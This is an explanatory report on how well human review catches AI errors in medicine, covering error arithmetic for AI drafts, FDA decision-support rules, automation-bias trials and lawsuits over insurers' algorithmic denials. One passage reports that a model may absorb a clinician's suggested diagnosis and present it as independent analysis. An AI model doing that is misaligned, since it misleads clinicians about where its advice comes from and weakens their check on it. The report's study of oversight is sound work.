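*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) notes that a poor draft adds work if the clinician rewrites it and puts the patient at risk if the clinician leaves the bad parts in. A hospital that judges its software by minutes saved would count the extra work as a failure, but it could mistake a risky message for a success because the clinician spent little time editing it.

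### How many errors reach patients

The number of AI errors that get past reviewers depends on three quantities:

errors reaching patients = drafts used × share of drafts with an error × share of those errors that reviewers miss

If 5.3% of the 7,545 notes at Davis had a serious error as drafts, that would be about 400 notes. About 40 of them would enter patients' records uncorrected if doctors missed one in ten, and about 270 if they missed two-thirds, as in the Biro simulation. The 270 figure is only an illustration, because doctors may well catch more errors in notes on visits they have just conducted than in replies to invented patients.

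A better model makes errors in a smaller share of drafts, but reviewers can get used to good drafts and miss a larger share of the faulty ones. The table illustrates this effect with invented figures for 10,000 drafts.

| Model and reviewers | Drafts with an error | Share missed | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 600 (6%) | 40% | 240 |
| Better model, equally alert reviewers | 300 (3%) | 40% | 120 |
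| Better model, less alert reviewers | 300 (3%) | 60% | 180 |
| Better model, reviewers hardly looking | 300 (3%) | 90% | 270 |

Reviewers are less alert in the third row than in the first, but fewer errors reach patients. In the fourth row, reviewers are so inattentive that patients would have been better off with the older model. The better model halves the error rate, so fewer errors reach patients as long as the share that reviewers miss stays below twice its original level, which is 80% here.

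The harm from inattention is limited because reviewers can, at worst, miss every error. If the older model's reviewers miss 40% of errors, fewer errors will get through with any model whose error rate is below 2.4%, even if nobody reads its drafts. If they already miss two-thirds, the threshold is 4%. Inattention is therefore a weaker argument against better models where reviewers perform as badly as the doctors in the Biro study. Reviewing still helps, because even those reviewers would catch 100 of the better model's 300 errors.

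Total harm also depends on how serious the remaining errors are. If 10% of the older model's 240 errors are serious, 24 serious errors reach patients. If the better model makes fewer trivial mistakes, so that 20% of its 180 errors are serious, the number rises to 36.

Any estimate of how much clinicians' alertness falls as models improve is still an assumption. The Boston study of GPT-4 included a warning that clinicians might become less vigilant as their trust grows, but it did not measure this. Trials of diagnostic advice have tested reliance on AI more directly, though checking a diagnosis is a different task from checking a message.

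### The reply that unaided clinicians also make errors

None of the error rates above includes the mistakes doctors make when they write without AI. A hospital could therefore accept all these figures and still argue that AI drafts make patients safer, because tired doctors also leave things out. The Davis survey counted an omission when the draft lacked something the doctor would have included without the AI, so it compares the scribe with what doctors believe they would have written rather than with notes they actually wrote.

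Some evidence supports the hospital's argument. Chen and colleagues compared the clinical content of the Boston doctors' replies and found poor agreement when the doctors wrote their own, with an average score of 0.10 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.52 when the doctors edited GPT-4's drafts, so a patient's advice would have depended less on which doctor answered. But doctors who all accept the same mistaken draft also agree with one another, so the higher score does not prove that the advice was accurate.

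In a small study of questions about the retina, included in the review by Hu and colleagues, specialists working with AI produced the best replies overall. In another often-cited result, health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' answers in 78.6% of evaluations. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that the questions came from a public forum, without full clinical histories, and that the chatbot's answers were much longer. The evaluators judged the quality and empathy of the text, and nobody measured patient outcomes.

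Whether AI helps can depend on how often doctors make errors without it. Suppose a clinic answers 10,000 messages, and its doctors use the older model's drafts for 2,000 of them. Using the older model's figures from the table, 48 AI errors reach patients. The clinic then adopts the better model, and its doctors, now less alert, use 6,000 drafts, so 108 AI errors reach patients. But the doctors now write only 4,000 replies themselves instead of 8,000. If 3% of the replies they write themselves contain errors, total errors fall from 288 to 228. If 1% do, total errors rise from 128 to 148. The totals are equal at 1.5%.

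Researchers could test how AI drafts affect the quality of doctors' replies by randomly assigning real patient messages to two groups. Doctors would answer one group unaided and the other with AI drafts, at their normal workload. Independent clinicians with access to the patient's full record would then judge every reply as sent, without knowing which group it came from. They would need to count omissions as well as false statements, and rate how serious each error was. The researchers should also record how long patients waited for a reply.

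In a small study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors, so a full trial should test both ways of editing. It would also need far more messages, about 3,800 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2%, and more if some doctors make many more errors than others.

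To study AI scribes, researchers could record every visit, have doctors write half of the notes themselves, and compare all the final notes with the recordings. Hospitals that already record visits for a scribe would need little extra equipment, but patients would have to consent and doctors would have to agree to go back to typing notes for half of their appointments.

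## Diagnostic advice: can the clinician check it independently?

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted message can compare it with what she would have written. Checking a diagnosis is harder, because she may have asked for advice when she did not know the answer. US law still relies on her check. Software that helps to diagnose disease normally counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. The exemption applies only if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

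### The four criteria

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the agency's current guidance on it as final, though the guidance does not bind anyone in the way the statute does. According to that guidance, FDA (2026), software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
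2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly is a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

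Exempt software needs no FDA clearance, so the agency doesn't have to check how often the software's advice is right, and the clinician's judgment takes the place of that check.

Because the statute refers to what the software is intended to do, a developer has to design and label the product so that a clinician could review its advice, but does not have to show that clinicians really do. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but does not specify which errors a clinician should be able to find.

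The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the information it needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing data. One example in the guidance is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer tells clinicians that the training data covered 100,000 cases from ten sites, but doesn't tell them which parts of the patient's record the program uses or which variables most influenced the result. The FDA would regulate this program as a device.

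### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer a list of options even if only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not changed its reading of the statute. The FDA also has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

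The new guidance also allows software to calculate certain risk scores, such as a patient's future risk of a heart attack, though not the risk over the next 24 hours. Software may also suggest a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, as long as it does not analyse the image itself.

The FDA still excludes advice on urgent decisions from the exemption, but for a different reason. It used to exclude such advice under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contained no such limit. It now relies on the fourth, arguing that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Trials with doctors, several of them very recent,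 provide much better evidence of this bias.

The guidance mentions AI as one of the methods a developer might have to describe, but according to Covington, it does not address how generative AI, such as a chatbot for clinicians, could meet the criteria.

### A diagnosis with cited reasons

Suppose a family doctor sees a 52-year-old man who is tired and has sore knuckles. A blood test shows a high level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron. The doctor enters the history and results into a language model, which proposes hereditary haemochromatosis, an inherited condition in which the body absorbs too much iron. The output includes three reasons (the ferritin, the joint pain and an uncle with liver disease) and a link to a clinical guideline.

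The software meets the first criterion because it uses a finished laboratory result rather than the signal from the laboratory's instrument. If it also interpreted a scan of the man's liver, it would be a device. It meets the second criterion because ferritin levels and published guidelines are both medical information.

The third criterion is harder to meet. The software gives its advice to a doctor, as it should, but offers only one diagnosis. In the FDA's example, diagnostic software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But inflammation, heavy drinking and fatty liver disease can all raise ferritin, so this software ought to list them too.

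For the fourth criterion, the doctor can confirm the ferritin level in the record and then read the guideline. She would find that the diagnosis also depends on transferrin saturation, a second blood test she has not ordered. Software that followed the FDA's recommendations would have shown her that this result was missing.

Other parts of the fourth criterion are a poor fit for language models. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data behind the advice represents their own patients. The developer of a model trained on vast amounts of general text could hardly describe that data usefully, though it could publish the results of tests on similar patients. The three stated reasons may also have had little to do with how the model reached its answer, a problem Drapeau raised about AI in manufacturing.

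An omission would be hard to spot, as it was at Purolea. If the model ignored a note about an infection last week that had raised the man's ferritin, all three reasons would still be accurate.

### What doctors do when the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known early experiment, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

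Each of those suggestions was just a rating, whereas a language model's answer can come with supporting arguments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

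Half of the physicians received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group. If the whole loss in diagnostic reasoning came from the three cases with planted errors, the score on those cases fell by about 28 points.

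The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but it probably overstates the harm because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. A physician who spotted every planted error and relied on her own knowledge could still score lower than a colleague who had the right answer on the screen. The researchers would have needed a third group without AI to separate the effect of misleading advice from the loss of good advice.

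*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a remedy. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

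The ratings and traffic lights came from three language models from different families. The physicians may have taken a red light as a prompt to think harder, as the researchers hoped. But they may also have just believed the light, in which case other AI systems did the checking and the physicians passed on the result. A hospital that adopted this remedy would need to know how often the light was green for a wrong diagnosis.

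The overall harm from automation bias can be small if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total, the pathologist did worse by adopting the AI's error. Those 12 are one in ten of the model's errors, so the low overall rate is largely due to the model's accuracy. Because this model analyses images, it would count as a device under US law.

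### Whether stated reasons help the doctor to check

Two experiments in 2026 examined the reasons that accompany AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers with links to its sources. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

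Sources helped physicians correct their mistakes. Physicians who were initially wrong switched to CORA's correct answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. But apparent support also made wrong answers more convincing. When physicians started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

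These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Some physicians may have favored CORA's answer first and then read the source generously. Still, the researchers told them to judge the sources separately from the answer and repeated the instruction above every rating. A doctor in a busy clinic would probably check less carefully.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 published cases with images. One group worked without AI. Each of the others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

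Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other formats produced gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better answers rather than better checking, because the format also affected the model's accuracy. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right with step-by-step reasoning, against 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. Among cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. However, that comparison is inconclusive because it left out the cases where the format mattered most.

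Radiologists were also about as likely to follow a diagnosis when its explanation was incorrect as when it was correct. This casts further doubt on whether they were checking the reasoning, since bad reasoning should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis.

Ranked lists were the most misleading format. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. When they saw a single wrong diagnosis instead, the figures were 25% and 31%. The groups did not all face the same errors, so the true gap may be smaller. The FDA's 2022 guidance required lists partly to leave the choice to the clinician, but in this trial a list seems to have made its first item more persuasive.

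*AI Consilium* (2026) cites two earlier studies with similar findings. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Doctors are therefore most likely to defer on the difficult cases for which they most want advice.

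The doctor can also make the advice less independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may absorb a diagnosis the clinician suggested and later present it as if it came from a separate analysis. If the family doctor had asked "Could this be iron overload?", a yes would have been weak evidence. She would do better to enter only the findings and withhold her suspicion until she has read the answer.

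### AI alone against doctors with AI

If doctors accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, requiring their approval could make diagnosis worse. Several trials support this objection. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

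In two later trials described in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than without it but did not clearly beat AI alone. In a 2025 trial by the same group on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and both arrangements improved on conventional resources. These results do not establish that the doctors made the AI's answers worse, but they give no evidence that the doctors improved them.

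The CORA experiment allows a more direct test because its published figures show what happened whenever the physician and the AI disagreed. The table breaks down all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

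If the physicians had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right 644 times (87.5%) instead of 608 times (82.6%). They correctly rejected 31 wrong answers from CORA, but they kept their own wrong answer 61 times when CORA's was right. Six times they abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given.

On this test, the human override lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. But the test used multiple-choice questions from existing question banks, which might have been in the language model's training data. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA without physicians on open-ended questions from newer case reports. Running on Llama 4, a model from the same family as the one the physicians used, it answered 62.2% correctly. Open-ended questions are harder to guess correctly, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a hospital should not expect 87.5% accuracy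 on its own patients.

Case vignettes, the short written descriptions used in most of these trials, favour AI in other ways. Someone has already done a large part of the diagnosis by talking to the patient, examining them and deciding which findings to include. A real patient may forget to mention a new medicine that a vignette would list. Vignettes also have a known answer, whereas many people who visit a family doctor have symptoms that clear up before anyone identifies the cause.

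The scoring can also favor AI. The rubric in the 2024 trial gave credit for evidence supporting and opposing each diagnosis, and for suggesting the next steps. Language models tend to write all of this out, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may know it and not write it down. None of these limits shows that doctors would outperform AI in a clinic, which researchers can only find out by studying real patients.

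### The Penda Health trial

The largest such trial of a language model in primary care took place at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private network, runs in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Between them, the patients saw 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the officers to use a version of the clinics' record system that included AI advice.

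The software sent GPT-4o what the officer had typed, without the patient's identity, and displayed suggestions with a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a critical concern. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice. The AI was therefore commenting on a person's work, whereas usually a person reviews an AI's draft.

The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, a missed diagnosis or an emergency referral. These affected 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the AI might have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one additional failure per 1,000. Independent reviewers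 linked no serious harm to the software, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Expert reviewers, all Kenyan family physicians, were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the AI. But treatment failures did not clearly fall, which is a good reason for caution about trials that score only written reasoning.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. The published totals imply that in at least 439 cases, the officer did not fully follow sound advice and had no justification.

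These results strengthen the case against the human override, since here too people mostly erred by rejecting good advice. However, the reviewers had not examined the patients, and officers may have had reasons they did not record. The reviewers also judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 of the 1,000 cases. If the AI had been making the decisions, nobody could have stopped that advice from being carried out.

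The trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether patients would have been better off without the officer's final say. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse such a group for now. Researchers could instead record what the AI would have decided for each patient, hide this from the clinician, and compare the two decisions once the outcome was known. They would still have to estimate what would have happened to most patients under the other decision.

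Few other trials come this close to ordinary practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken advice during a consultation and found some sign of overreliance, but the consultations were simulated. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, reviewed evaluations published from 2011 to 2025 and described the effects on clinical decisions and patients' outcomes as uncertain. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, or just advice that is harder to dispute.

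### Who is sued when the advice is wrong, or right

In a US malpractice case, the patient generally must show that the clinician failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A clinician who followed wrong advice from software cannot escape liability just by blaming the software, because she was supposed to use her own judgment.

The fourth criterion may make the clinician's legal position worse. Software qualifies for the exemption only if its maker intends clinicians not to rely primarily on its advice. If a patient sues the maker, the company can cite its labeling as evidence that the decision was the doctor's. The patient might also sue the hospital for choosing a poor tool or for its employee's negligence. The AMA's recent proposals to shift liability for defective products towards vendors would help doctors, but are not yet law.

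A doctor who rejects advice that turns out to be right faces a different risk, because the software may record the warning. If a US clinic used a system like Penda's, a patient's lawyer could show the jury a red alert and the time the doctor dismissed it.

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented mock jurors with a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if they learned that AI had detected the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect. They read a short description and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate, so real verdicts could differ.

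A radiologist who knows about such findings has a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even if she considers it a false alarm. The patient may then have an unnecessary scan or biopsy, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Fear of liability would discourage the independent judgment that the exemption for decision support depends on.

Doctors could protect themselves to some extent by writing down their own diagnosis before reading the AI's, and then their reason for accepting or rejecting its advice. These notes would be good evidence that they had thought about the case, but would not help much if the reason was poor, since the patient's lawyer could read it to the jury alongside the correct diagnosis.

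## Insurance denials: what counts as a physician's decision

US health insurers use utilization review to check whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. Many rules require a clinician to make or review any denial on medical grounds. Unlike most doctors who accept bad diagnostic advice, a doctor who signs an insurer's denial usually has not met the patient, and may have little more to go on than a billing code and a software flag. Lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, depend on how much the clinician has to do.

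### How a request becomes a denial

Insurers can review care before a patient receives it (prior authorization), during a stay in a facility, or when the bill arrives. Suppose a surgeon requests approval for a knee operation. Software checks whether the patient's plan covers the procedure and whether the request meets the insurer's medical criteria. If both are true, the software may approve the operation within seconds.

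If something doesn't match, a nurse typically reads the request and either approves it or passes it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. After a denial, the patient or surgeon can ask the insurer to reconsider, and can often then appeal to an independent reviewer.

Former insurance executives told ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. An insurer may therefore save money by paying for a cheap test without reviewing the bill, unless it can make denials cheaper.

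### Cigna's PxDx: 1.2 seconds per denial

In autumn 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's insurance plan, refused to pay the $350 bill for the test in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

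She was using PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular conditions. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list. A ProPublica reporter told PBS that it approves claims that match. It marks the others for denial, and medical directors sign the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

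According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that describing its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect, but it declined to elaborate. It also said that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after the patient has had the service. That is true of the test already done, but a patient left with a $350 bill may well refuse the next one. In a later statement, quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

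Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The most important ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Under the patients' plans, a medical director was to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this term because doctors used PxDx to issue the denials, but the judge held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

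He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of California's Health and Safety Code, which lets only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

The judge was interpreting the plans and the statute. At this stage he had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm."

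The judge did examine evidence on whether PxDx had handled the patients' insurance claims. Cigna sends a particular letter after a PxDx denial, and one of its medical officers stated that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on file. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary, so the court dismissed their legal claims about the system. Patients rarely know what happened inside the insurer, which Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes as a common obstacle in such cases.

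A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the stipulation, both sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

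### UnitedHealth's nH Predict: who decides when a stay ends

nH Predict concerns patients who are still in a nursing facility, unlike PxDx, which handles small bills for completed tests. nH Predict is made by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay for members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. One member, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 and later needed physical therapy. UnitedHealth stopped covering his care, and his family appealed. His estate and other patients or their families are now suing the company in Minnesota.

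The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. They also allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Their most quoted claim is that the model has a "90% error rate", as reported in Law360's *Insurer's Dismissal Motion Partially Denied In Suit Alleging It Illegally Employs AI* (2025). The original complaint based this figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal, not the share of the model's predictions that are wrong.

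UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says nH Predict uses past cases to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, whom the company describes as mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve coverage but cannot deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the case individually and decides. UnitedHealth says these doctors do not rely on nH Predict.

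The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set review dates for a patient's stay, though it says they have the final say over the schedule. Even if every medical director decides independently of the tool's prediction, the prediction could affect when they are asked to decide. If the tool predicts 14 days for one patient and 21 for another, the first may face a possible denial a week earlier.

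The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the court can consider whether the company did what it promised without deciding whether each patient was entitled to more care. DLA Piper (2025) argued that this reasoning made similar suits possible. An insurer could try to avoid them by removing the promise from its documents, but it would still have to obey the federal rules on who reviews a denial.

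In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's design goals, expected cost savings and internal oversight, and on how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined staff. The company does not have to produce the source code. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase justifies examining the documents, but it could also reflect other changes naviHealth made, such as stricter review by its doctors.

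UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### What the rules require

The California provision in the Cigna case restricts who may deny care but doesn't mention software. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules for AI, algorithms and other software tools. A tool must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. It may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's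 history and individual circumstances.

The law requires more than a doctor's name on a denial. A medical director who sees only a diagnosis code and a procedure code has not considered the patient's history. The law does not specify how long the doctor must spend or which documents to open, so a regulator has to work out from the insurer's records whether the doctor considered what the law requires.

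Under federal rule 42 CFR 422.101, a Medicare Advantage plan must base decisions about medical necessity on factors that include the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. If the plan expects to deny all or part of a request, section 422.566 requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review it first. The reviewer must have expertise suited to the service but does not have to share the treating doctor's specialty.

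The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need to stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of doing almost exactly what the guidance prohibits.

Three recent state laws take different approaches:

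- Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, says that an AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.
- Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars utilization reviewers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". It still allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection.
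- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

The table applies the wording of the four state laws to some possible arrangements. Courts or regulators could read the less certain ones differently.

| Arrangement | California | Nebraska | Texas | Arizona |
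|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software denies a request and no person looks at it | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Software marks requests for denial and a doctor signs them unread | Barred | Probably barred | Barred | Barred |
| Software recommends denial and a doctor reads the file and agrees | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Software approves a request and no person looks at it | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

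In Nebraska, an insurer could argue that a signed denial rests on both the algorithm and the doctor. The California judge's reasoning about the button would be a good reply, because a doctor who reads nothing adds no basis for the decision. In Texas, by contrast, even a doctor who reads the file and agrees with the software may have used it "partly" to make the denial, because the law's definition of an automated decision system includes one that only suggests or recommends a conclusion. A cautious insurer there would hide the software's recommendation until the doctor had decided, which would also reduce the risk of automation bias.

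### Why software may approve care but not deny it

Nearly all these rules restrict denials but not approvals. California's is slightly ambiguous. It bars software from denying care, then allows only a licensed professional to make "a determination of medical necessity", which could include an approval. But that reading would require a clinician to read even the most routine request, and the first half of the provision mentions only decisions that go against the patient.

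The main reason for the difference is that a doctor has already recommended the care. If the insurer's software approves an operation, for example, it goes ahead on the responsibility of the surgeon who examined the patient and recommended it. A denial overrules the surgeon's judgment, so it is reasonable to ask another clinician to take responsibility for it.

Insurers also have a financial reason to deny claims. An insurer will probably notice if its software approves too much, because it loses money. Excessive denials save it money, at least at first, so it relies on patients' complaints to find them, and many patients don't complain. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

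Approving claims automatically does cost money. Before 2014, Cigna paid every claim for one nervous system test without review. It estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. Some of those tests may have been unnecessary, and other plan members pay for such tests through their premiums.

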